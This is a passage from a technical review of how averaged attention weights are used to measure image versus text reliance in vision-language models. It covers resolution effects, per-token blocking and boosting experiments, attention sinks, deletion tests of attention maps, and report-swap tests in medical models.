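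However, greater sensitivity to the image doesn't always mean the model uses it better. The proportion of unchanged answers also fell on questions that don't require the image, from 69.33% to 37.00%. A model that used images only when they were relevant should have kept most of its answers to these questions.

### Image resolution and the scaling paradox

Any per-token measure has a built-in problem when a model turns larger pictures into more tokens. As the resolution increases, the number of image tokens grows with the square of the picture's width, and the larger denominator makes standard metrics show extreme text dominance. In *Diagnosing the Curse* (2026), He, Liao and colleagues call this the scaling paradox and consider the extreme dominance spurious.

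The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL with pictures from 112 by 112 to 896 by 896 pixels. The model makes one token from each 28 by 28 pixel square, so the number of image tokens rises from 16 to 1,024. If a prompt has 100 text tokens and the two modalities split the attention equally at every resolution, the MDI rises from 0.16 to 10.24. The same picture with the same total share of attention would count as image-dominant at the lowest resolution and strongly text-dominant at the highest.

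He and colleagues also argue that summarising a model by a few layers hides the true pattern of modality bias. Their replacement, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD), groups inputs by token count before analysing attention, so that it compares inputs of similar length. It then combines the layers using weights based on accuracy, to emphasise those that drive correct predictions. They report that DSMD removes the spurious drift and reflects the point at which higher resolution stops helping the model.

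Grouping by token count clearly improves comparisons of inputs within one model. It would also suit the test on MMMU-Pro, where question length may explain the result. It is less helpful for comparing models that split the same picture into different numbers of tokens, because the groups would differ.

Weighting layers by accuracy is harder to assess. A metric built using accuracy has an advantage when researchers check it against the benefit of higher resolution, because they measure that benefit by accuracy too. The absence of drift is also weak evidence, since a measure that never changed would not drift either. DSMD still starts from attention weights, so researchers would need to block attention in a layer to show that the layer drives correct predictions.

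Adding image tokens may also make the model less accurate, in which case some of the drift would reflect a real problem. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) attributes errors on enlarged or padded images to attention dilution, and illustrates this with attention maps of images for which a correct answer became wrong after the change. Maps of failures alone can't establish the cause, because dilution would not explain the errors if attention spread out just as much on images for which the answer stayed correct.

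## Averaging over generated words: one token at a time

A vision-language model computes a new set of attention weights for every word it writes. Most modality shares are averages over these words, as well as over layers and heads. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) averaged over layers and heads but not over words. They also blocked or amplified attention at chosen words to see whether the replies changed.

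### Naming a fruit, then solving a sum

In the main task, each prompt pairs a photograph of one of 11 kinds of fruit with a randomly chosen school maths puzzle. The model must reply in a set form, with one sentence naming the fruit and a second answering the puzzle. The fruit appears only in the picture and the puzzle only in the text, so the researchers know which input each sentence needs. They tested LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion.

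They divided everything the model can attend to into chunks, such as the image, the puzzle, the instruction and the words already generated. For generated token $t$ and chunk $c$, the share is

$$\alpha_t(c) = \frac{1}{L\,H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in c} A^{(l,h)}_{t,j}$$

This is the usual modality share without the average over generated tokens. At each step, the shares of all the chunks sum to one.

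Replies differ in length and wording, so the seventh token may be the fruit name in one reply and a full stop in another. To compare replies, Gupta and colleagues had another language model, Gemini, label each token by its role. The roles include the words that introduce the fruit, the fruit name, the transition between the two tasks, the words that introduce the sum, and its answer. They then averaged the shares over all tokens with the same role.

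Before doing so, they subtracted each chunk's mean share over all steps and examples. A chunk that always receives 0.3 of the attention then scores zero at every step. The subtraction makes it easy to see when attention to a chunk rises or falls, but it removes the chunk's overall level of attention, so an input that the model used equally at every word would look like one it never used.

### Attention at the fruit name

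In all four models, image attention peaked at the fruit name, where it was 0.030 to 0.063 higher than in the introductory words. Attention to the puzzle was 0.009 to 0.130 higher at the answer to the sum than in the words leading up to it. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again around the handoff. Attention to the words already generated grew steadily, no doubt partly because there were more of them at each step.

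When the researchers told LLaVA-OneVision-7B to solve the sum first, the order of the peaks reversed too. An average over the whole reply would not show this. Suppose an 18-token reply has an image share of 0.050 at every token except the fruit name, where it is 0.111 (the difference they measured for this model). The average is 0.053 wherever the fruit name comes in the reply.

Averaging over layers distorted the results less. In both 7-billion-parameter models, attention to the image rose above its usual level at the fruit name in the early, middle and late layers, with the sharpest peaks in the late layers. The average would have been misleading if attention had risen in some layers and fallen in others.

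The pattern also appears when the tasks are related. On ChartQA, where each prompt asked two questions about one chart, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention to the image peaked as the model generated each answer.

The word the model has just written also affects each reading. To generate the next token, the model computes the attention query at the position of the previous token, its newest input. After "strawberry", the query therefore comes from a word closely related to the picture, and image attention stays high while the model writes the full stop. For the same reason, attention to the puzzle rises at the end of a reply that finishes with the sum. High image attention at a punctuation mark therefore doesn't mean that the model needs the picture to choose that mark.

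### Lazy and total blocking

To test whether the peaks matter, Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image at chosen steps in two ways. Lazy blocking sets only the current token's attention to the image to zero, in every layer and head, so image information can still reach that token through other tokens. Total blocking prevents this by also stopping every other token after the image from attending to it.

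| | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in image attention at the fruit name | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Fruit accuracy, no blocking | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Lazy blocking at the fruit name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Total blocking at the fruit name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Total blocking at the introductory words | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

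For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, completely blocking the image as the model generated the fruit name cut accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%, but blocking it during the words just before did not reduce accuracy. The drop therefore can't be explained by hiding the image disrupting the model whenever it happens. For naming the fruit, attention averaged over all layers and heads tracked when the model used the image. This conclusion depends on measuring attention separately for each word and confirming those measurements with blocking tests.

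Some of the remaining 15% comes from guessing. With the image blocked, LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" for about 60% of the pictures, although only 8% showed bananas. The Qwen models could attend to the image again at the next step, and sometimes corrected themselves with replies such as "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges". The scoring counted these replies as correct, so the drops for Qwen understate how much those models depended on the image at that word.

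The gap between lazy and total blocking is about 18 points for both 7-billion-parameter models. In Qwen2.5-VL, the puzzle and the instruction come before the image, so neither can carry information from it. Image information can reach a new word indirectly only through the template markers after the image or the words already generated.

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest model, did much better under total blocking than under lazy blocking, even though total blocking hides more of the image. Under lazy blocking, it more often answered that there was no fruit or named something from the puzzle. Blocking can evidently disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with how much of the image it can use, so a drop in performance does not always mean lost information.

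The height of a peak is also a poor measure of how much different models rely on the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the smallest rise in image attention, but total blocking lowered its score by 37 points, a larger drop than in the 0.5B model with the largest rise.

Blocking the instruction at the handoff had a more specific effect. LLaVA-OneVision-7B usually named the fruit and then stopped, and the share of replies that answered the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%. Blocking the words already generated made the model repeat itself ("The fruit in the fruit in the fruit"), and it named a fruit in only 26% of replies.

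The evidence for the puzzle text is weaker. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's attention to the puzzle peaked clearly at the answer, but the model solved only 3.8% of the sums, so it rarely turned the information it attended to into a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues did not report a test that blocked the puzzle at that point, and with so few correct answers, such a test could have lowered accuracy only slightly.

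### Boosting attention at the right word

If blocking attention harms a reply, boosting it might help. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention weights on one input by a factor $\beta$ and rescaled all the weights to sum to one. An input with share $\alpha$ then has the share

$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\,\alpha}{1-\alpha+\beta\,\alpha}$$

They tried this on images with captions that misstate how two objects are arranged. The model has to describe both what the image shows and what the caption says. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the caption for both descriptions, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended more to the image when describing the image and more to the caption when describing the caption. The researchers therefore boosted the image at the first word of the spatial relation shown in the image, and the text at the first word of the relation stated in the caption. For comparison, they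 also boosted the image throughout the reply. The table gives the proportion of replies with both descriptions correct.

| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Right input boosted at the right word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

Boosting attention to the image throughout lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy even at describing the picture, from 24.3% to 15.1%. The targeted boost raised it to 52.9%. More attention to the image is therefore not always better, and the large gain suggests that this model had been attending to the wrong input at the crucial word.

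However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the constant boost also affects many more words. Boosting the wrong input at the same two words would be a better control. The method also requires knowing in advance which word depends on which input, which was known here because the reply had a fixed form.

Averaging also affects the reported strength of the boost. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, $\beta$ was 50 and the average image share was 0.0756, which the formula converts to 0.80, nearly 11 times as large. But the boost acts on each head separately. If half the heads had an image share of 0.15 and the rest had none, the average would rise only sixfold, from 0.075 to 0.45. The figure of 11 is therefore an upper limit on the increase in the average share.

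### Longer replies

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, applied the same layer and head average to eight models that write out long chains of reasoning. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the generated text came to dominate. To check this, they deleted all the image tokens partway through the reply. When they did this late enough, performance dropped very little, even though the deletion removed up to 59% of the prompt's tokens.

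By then, however, the reasoning written so far may already contain the information the model needs from the image, so the test shows only that the model no longer needs the image tokens themselves.

Sammani and Deligiannis also averaged by position in the reply instead of by role. If the weight on the image peaks once in every reply, but at a different point each time, the average shows no peak. A smooth decline in the average is therefore compatible with sharp peaks like the two on ChartQA. The later part of each curve covers only the longer replies, because the shorter ones have already ended.

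A falling image share could mean that the remaining words depend less on the image, or that the model is failing to use the image when they still depend on it. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) had five models list the coordinates of every point in scatter plots. On real charts, the proportion of GPT-5.6 Luna's points that matched a plotted marker fell from 61.4% in the first quarter of its output to 49.1% in the last. To check that the later points weren't just harder to read, they mirrored artificial charts so that the same points came at the other end of the list. On charts with a single series, accuracy was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when a model wrote the points late. In the worst cases, models stopped following the chart and invented regular grids, a failure that Goel and colleagues relate to reduced attention to the image.

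### Attention sinks

In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the largest share of attention often went to a token with no useful content. The marker at the start of the prompt received about 0.3 of the attention, yet blocking it at every step did not reduce fruit accuracy, which was 71.1% with blocking and 64.9% without. The increase is probably not a benefit of removing the marker, because accuracy was also about 71% when the researchers blocked the instruction at the handoff, after the model had already named the fruit.

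Images have sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that certain image tokens drew strong attention whatever word the model was processing. These tokens had extremely large values in a few fixed entries of their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these were entries 1,415 and 2,533, which also stand out in the token at the start of a text. They classed an image token as a sink if its value in one of these entries was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector.

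They then blocked text tokens from attending to these sink tokens, which had little effect on performance. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks also added much shorter vectors to the text tokens than other image tokens did, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for separator tokens in BERT.

The attention that sinks absorb still affects the model's output. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that focused on meaningful parts of the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language ability, from 31.1 to 33.7. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. This is probably because a head with nothing to contribute can add almost nothing by putting its attention on a sink,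 and moving that attention elsewhere forces it to contribute.

An analyst can leave sinks out of a modality share, as with separators, but dropping text sinks raises the image share, while dropping image sinks lowers it. Suppose the first token of the prompt receives 0.30 of the attention, the rest of the text 0.40, the image sinks 0.20 and the rest of the image 0.10.

| Tokens counted | Text | Image |
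|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% |
| All except the first token | 57% | 43% |
| All except the image sinks | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| All except both kinds of sink | 80% | 20% |

The image's share ranges from 12.5% to 43% for the same set of weights.

Attention can also move between the two kinds of sink without much effect on the answers. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that the key vector of an image sink points in nearly the same direction as that of the main text sink. When they edited the image sinks' keys in four models to remove this similarity, the attention returned to the text sink, whose share rose by 0.10 to 0.21 (from 0.44 to 0.65 in InternVL3.5-8B). A modality share that counted every token would have moved strongly towards text, even though accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

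Always leaving sinks out would also be a mistake. In most of Gemma-4's layers, tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question can't reach the text sink and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens pass on vectors of ordinary size, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that editing them changed the model's output. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) also reports that sinks inherited from the image encoder play a crucial role in vision-language models. Researchers therefore need to test whether a sink is safe to ignore in each model.

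Sinks can also distort comparisons between words. Suppose the first token receives 0.40 of the attention at one word and 0.20 at the next, and the image gets a quarter of the remainder each time. The image's share rises from 0.15 to 0.20 only because the sink's share has fallen. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove this false peak. But a changing sink can't explain the results for the fruit task, because a weaker sink would raise the shares of the image and the puzzle together, and they peaked at different words.

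Within a single head, dropping a sink and rescaling the rest is straightforward. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the attention scores of two other tokens, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_i} = e^{\,z_j - z_i}$$

The sink's score doesn't appear in this ratio, so changing that score alone leaves the ratio the same. But Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Sink Token* that the direction of the sink's key also affects how much attention other tokens receive. Their keys may partly point the same way or the opposite way, which raises or lowers that attention. Reducing this component in every key changed how attention was divided between image and question tokens, and raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 5.1 points. Leaving the sink token out of the count doesn't remove this influence from the remaining weights.

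### The system prompt as a third group

Many comparisons of image and text attention leave out the system prompt. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the system prompt often received over 70% of the attention. The paper counts everything before the image as system attention, including the first token, which is usually an attention sink.

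Researchers studied why LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" too often. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, the right answer is "yes" for 42% of the questions, but the model answered "yes" to 90% of them. They changed the attention weights in the last eight of the model's 32 layers.

| Change to the system prompt's attention | Accuracy | Proportion of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
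| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
| Removed | 45.7% | 89.3% |
| Moved to image and text in proportion to their weights | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| Moved to the image | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Moved to the text | 58.0% | 39.1% |

Removing the system prompt's attention had almost no effect, as one would expect if most of it came from sinks. Dividing it between the image and the text had a large effect, but a share that compares only those two inputs would not show the change. Suppose the system prompt has 0.70 of the attention, the image 0.10 and the text 0.20. After the proportional transfer, the image has 0.33 and the text 0.67. The image still has one third of the two inputs' combined attention, but each input's weight is 3.3 times as large, so they add much more to the token's vector.

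The last two rows are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger image share means better use of the image. From the same starting weights, moving everything to the image would raise its share of the image-text total from 33% to 80%, and moving everything to the text would lower it to 10%, yet the transfer to text gave the higher accuracy. Attention to the question may also supply image information this late in the network.

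Part of the improvement may come from the model answering "no" more often in general, which helps if it says "yes" too often. On MME, where the model already said "yes" slightly too rarely, the proportional transfer made "yes" answers even rarer and cut accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8%. Chan and colleagues instead suggest that the transfer helps the model with fine detail, which MME requires less often than the other benchmarks. The effect also depends on the model. The proportional transfer brought no consistent gain in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and never improved Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

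## Averaged attention maps as evidence for an answer

A modality share is a single number for the whole image. An attention map averages the same weights in much the same way, but keeps a separate value for each image patch and displays these values as a heatmap over the image. People often treat such a heatmap as a reason to trust the model's answer.

People may use a heatmap to support three different claims: that the model attended to a region, that its answer depended on the region, and that the answer is right. A model may attend to a banana and correctly answer "yellow", yet give the same answer when someone covers the banana. Another model's answer may depend entirely on the pixels around a dog's neck, yet wrongly state that the dog has no collar.

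### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that an answer deserves more trust when the model focuses its attention sharply on the relevant part of the image. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, as in SCOUT's maps, and rescaled the result so that the shares $\tilde m_s$ of the image patches sum to one. Because of this rescaling, the map's brightness doesn't show how much attention the image received as a whole.

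They measured sharpness in two ways. One is the spatial entropy,

$$H_s = -\sum_s \tilde m_s \log \tilde m_s$$

which runs from zero for a single patch to 6.36 for an even spread over LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches. For the other, they selected the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, counted how many separate groups these patches form on the image, and subtracted one. A score of zero means a single focus.

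Neither measure predicted whether an answer was right. Over 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of groups and −0.012 for entropy. The 95% confidence intervals stay within 0.047 of zero, and a correlation that large would explain about 0.2% of the variation in correctness. The examples combine 1,000 questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, with 2,000 on counting and spatial relations and 90 open-ended ones. Pooling such different tasks could hide relationships that run in opposite directions, but sharpness also failed to predict correctness for each model on POPE alone, where its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.501 and 0.505 (0.5 is chance).

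This is strong evidence against using the sharpness of an averaged map as a sign of reliability. It is weaker evidence about attention to the relevant region, because neither measure depends on where the attention falls. Moving all the attention from a dog to a sofa of the same shape would leave both scores unchanged. Averaging over heads can also hide how focused each head is. If two heads each put all their image attention on a different patch, each has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

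Attention sinks may matter even more. *VisionQ* (2026), which tests vision-language models as judges of computer-vision outputs, reports that 10% to 13% of image tokens received 86% to 91% of the image attention under every prompt. A single sink with more than 30% of the image attention sets the group count to zero, regardless of how the model distributes the rest.

One of Mann and colleagues' examples may involve a sink. When they asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar, it wrongly answered no. Its attention had a single focus and an entropy of 0.321, which by their formula means one patch had at least 90% of the image attention. They present the case as a sharp map with a wrong answer, but a patch that dominates an average over all heads could as easily be a sink as a patch showing the dog's neck.

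They also tested whether features from selected heads could predict correctness. Features from the heads that contributed most to the output explained less than 1% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8% for PaliGemma, a correlation of about 0.28. The 8% figure is the best of several combinations, so it probably overstates how well the method works. For LLaVA, a classifier trained on the attention in all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.956 for one trained on the hidden state, the vector that the model computes for a token in a given layer.

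So attention contains some information about correctness, though not in a form a person could read off a heatmap. Hidden states are not always much better. On POPE, they gave an AUROC of 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma, and on two other benchmarks PaliGemma's output confidence predicted correctness better than its hidden states did. A hidden-state classifier also does not show which part of the image an answer depended on.

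Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same correlations for the same three models and the same number of examples. The two teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides independent support from LaViDa-LLaDA, a model that fills in the words of an answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. The mean, peak and entropy of its attention to the image barely differed between hallucinated words and words the image supported. That analysis covers only three layers of one model.

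These results don't make attention irrelevant to the answers. When Mann, Saravanan and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. These drops are compatible with the near-zero correlations, because a model can need those patches whether or not it interprets them correctly. But the main results don't include the loss from masking a random 30% of patches, which might also lower accuracy by several points. The drops therefore show that the models used the image, but not that the patches with the most attention mattered most.

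### The right region and the wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked the part of each image that contains the evidence for the answer. They compared attention to the patches inside and outside the marked area. In the deeper layers, patches with the evidence received much more attention than the others, even when the model answered wrongly. In one example, the model attended to the right place on a picture of a Logitech product but mentioned a "nano receiver" that was not there, probably because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in its training text.

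These comparisons average over all the wrong answers, so they don't measure the proportion of errors in which the model attended to the evidence. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes some errors in which the attention map marks the right region but the text gives it the wrong attribute, and others in which the map shows almost no attention to the region.

Liu and colleagues then used the maps to improve the answers. With about 100 annotated examples, they found the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked areas. For each new image, they averaged the attention over heads and over those layers, removed isolated bright spots and smoothed the result. They darkened the areas with little attention, by up to half, and gave the model the altered image.

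They tested this on four datasets that require reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The proportion of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, and by 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. However, the highlighted images for the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used attention from Qwen2.5-VL, because extracting their own caused memory problems. The gains for those models therefore can't show that a model had failed to use evidence it had attended to. The table covers the four models that used attention from their own family. Their gains average 5.5 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on using attention from a different family.

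| Model | AUROC for locating the evidence, all layers averaged | AUROC, selected layers with clean-up | Exact match, original image | Exact match, highlighted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.685 | 0.852 | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.570 | 0.791 | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.595 | 0.800 | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.618 | 0.812 | 69.3% | 75.3% |

Averaging attention over every layer located the evidence poorly, not far above chance for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Some of the improvement in the next column comes from removing bright spots and smoothing, but the choice of layers clearly matters. Without either step, averaging only the second half of the layers raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AUROC from 0.685 to 0.795.

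The better answers show that the maps contain useful information about where the evidence is, but they don't establish that the models hadn't used this evidence the first time. Darkening the rest of the picture also removes distractions, which would help a model that had used the evidence but given too much weight to something else.

### Deleting what the map highlights

Researchers test whether an answer depended on a region by hiding the region and asking the question again. In a common version of this deletion test, used in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025), they remove pixels from the highest value on the map to the lowest and record how quickly the answer's score falls. Hiding a random region of the same size provides a baseline, since any damage to a picture may change the answer.

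*AnswerMap* (2026) applies a simple form of the test to questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. It divides each image into 64 cells, greys out the 8 cells with the highest map values, and counts how often the answer changes. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects.

| How the deleted region was chosen | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
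|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Greying one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| The paper's own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On TextVQA, hiding the regions with the most attention in a single layer changed the answer more than twice as often as hiding random ones. On GQA, it did no better than chance. Many of the GQA answers did depend on particular regions, because the paper's own maps found regions whose removal changed 22.4% of them. To make these maps, the researchers show the model one strip of the image at a time and ask whether it contains what the question is about. The attention maps mostly missed those regions. (The "best" layer was the best at locating described objects in another dataset, so a different layer might have done better here.)

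*AnswerMap* also cites *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song and colleagues, 2026). According to this account, the faithfulness of attention varies between inputs, and often no single attended region is necessary for the answer.

*VisionQ* maps attention from the answer position, averaged over heads and over layers chosen by Liu and colleagues' method. These maps leave out any image information that reaches the answer through the question tokens. In the blocking experiments on LLaVA, blocking the answer position from attending to the image lowered the probability of the answer by about 2% to 16%, while blocking the question tokens from attending to it lowered the probability by 25% to 35%.

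Two other papers report more favourable results. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines a model's attention over every head and layer into one map for each token of an answer about a chart. It concludes from a deletion test that these maps are causally faithful to the model's behaviour. This directly supports averaging over a whole model, at least on charts. The contrast between TextVQA and GQA suggests caution in extending the result to ordinary photographs, where the evidence for an answer may be less confined to one place.

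Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) report the largest effect in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. Their model generates a description of what to check in the image, and an added module then attends to the image and passes 32 vectors of visual information to the language model. The model scored 83.8% on V* Bench, which tests fine detail and the relative position of objects. Masking random regions lowered the score by 6.1 points, while masking the same number of the most-attended regions lowered it by 47.3 points, to 36.5%.

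The random control makes this good evidence that the answers depended on the highlighted regions. But the map comes from one purpose-built attention layer, not from averaging an ordinary model's attention. Training also rewarded the module when its attention matched a map from another vision-language model and the answer was correct. The benchmark also suits the test, because a targeted mask can easily cover a small detail completely, while a random mask will usually miss it.

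### What a changed or unchanged answer means

A photograph with grey squares is unlike the images a model was trained on, so an answer may change because the picture is unusual rather than because evidence is missing. The kind of mask seems to matter little. In the TextVQA test, blurring the cells with the most attention in the best layer changed 19.3% of the answers, and turning them grey changed 18.8%. Comparison with random regions controls for much of the effect of masking in general, but a random region often falls on sky or wall, and a grey square in the middle of an object may be more likely to change the answer.

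Wahba and colleagues use a stricter control to test the maps for words such as "a" and "the". To check the map for "a" in "a horse", they hide the region it highlights and measure how far the probability of "horse" falls. They then subtract the average fall when they instead hide the regions highlighted for similar words that introduce other objects in the caption. If the maps highlight the same sinks for every word, the score is zero, however much hiding those sinks lowers the probability. They found evidence that a model's map for "a" often already highlights the object the model is about to name.

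An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used an object detector to find the region that each question was about, blurred it and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of the questions. In a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 questions, they barely changed for 41.5% of the questions when Zhang blurred only the region, compared with 6% when the whole image was blurred. A map that highlighted exactly the right region would therefore often fail a deletion test.

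Zhang attributes this insensitivity to models failing to use visual evidence, but the rest of the picture may also have been enough to answer the question. A kitchen without its oven still looks like a kitchen, and *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence remains. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* reduces the problem by keeping only questions for which every model clearly needed the image. These made up 34% to 47% of the questions in three benchmarks, so its deletion scores don't describe the rest.

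An answer can clearly depend on a region of the image and still be wrong. *AnswerMap* repeats its deletion test on POPE questions to which the model had answered yes. Hiding the region highlighted by the paper's own map overturned 41.0% of the correct answers and 69.5% of the false ones, in which the model had reported an absent object. The gap arises partly because the false answers were less stable, with 11.2% changing after a random deletion, compared with 1.4% of the correct ones. Still, by the usual standard of a deletion test, the maps for the hallucinated objects would count as more faithful than those for the real ones.

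## Attention shares beside exchanged inputs and Shapley values

Hiding part of an image tests whether an answer depended on that part. To test whether it depended on a whole modality, researchers can exchange that input for another patient's and leave the other inputs unchanged. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* with models that read medical images and clinical text, and also examined the models' attention.

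### Swapping the report or the X-ray

The study used 10,000 chest X-rays with their radiology reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes from FairVLMed. Six models classified the X-rays as normal or abnormal and the eye patients as having glaucoma or not. Four were general models (LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-2 VL, Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro) and two were medical ones (Med-LLaVA and MedGemma). None received extra training for these tasks.

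A text swap replaces a patient's text with that of someone who has the opposite diagnosis and keeps the patient's own image. An image swap replaces the image instead and keeps the text. In both cases, the original patient's diagnosis counts as the right answer. Unlike retraining without an input, swapping tests the trained model itself.

On MIMIC-CXR, swapping the text lowered the performance of Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 by more than 20 points and turned a right answer into a wrong one in over 60% of cases. Swapping the image had little effect. The gap between the effects of text and image swaps was smaller for Med-LLaVA.

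*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, half normal and half abnormal, and added commercial models. The table gives accuracies.

| Model | Own image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
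| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Both swaps give the model an image and a text that point to opposite diagnoses. After a text swap, only the image's diagnosis counts as correct, so a model that usually follows the text scores 0.18, far below guessing. After an image swap, the text's diagnosis counts as correct. The two accuracies therefore measure the same behaviour, and in each row they add up to between 0.98 and 1.00. Together they show only that these models follow the text in about four out of five conflicts.

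In the 2025 study, the models' confidence also became badly calibrated after text swaps. For Med-LLaVA and Llama 3.2, higher confidence even went with more errors. This probably has the same cause, because a model that relies on the report will give wrong answers with high confidence whenever answers are scored against the image.

### The attention evidence

For each word $t$ that a model generates, Restrepo and colleagues take its attention to all the input tokens and split it into a text part and an image part:

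$$A_t = \big[A_t^{(T)},\, A_t^{(I)}\big]$$

They set the weight on the first token to zero, because that token often acts as an attention sink. They then look at how attention to the image and attention to the text change from word to word. In the one example they publish, attention to the text shifts as the model writes "yes", "condition" and "is", while attention to the image stays much the same. They conclude that the image has little influence on what the model writes.

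The attention pattern agrees with the swap test but adds almost no evidence. Stable attention to the image isn't necessarily low, because a share of 0.6 at every word would be as steady as one of 0.06, and the paper doesn't report the shares. Only "yes" expresses the diagnosis, so attention at the other two words is barely relevant to it. A small change in attention can also matter a great deal, as it did in the fruit-naming experiments.

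Zeroing the first token also leaves any attention sinks among the image tokens in place. The case for text dominance in these models depends on the results of exchanging inputs.

### When the report already contains the answer

A model may ignore an X-ray because it can't read the image or because the report makes the image unnecessary. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how often swapping the X-ray changed a model's answers, with and without the report. MedGemma-27B answered 14 questions about each of 3,199 cases, once with the right X-ray and once with an X-ray from another study, usually of the same patient. Its answer changed in 4.26% of trials when it had the report and in 20.94% when it didn't.

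The low figure therefore doesn't show that the model can't use X-rays. Without the report, its answers changed three times as often when a separate X-ray classifier also gave different results for the finding in question, so the model was responding at least partly to relevant content. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and medical devices, however, answers changed less often without the report than with it, because without it the model answered yes for nearly every X-ray.

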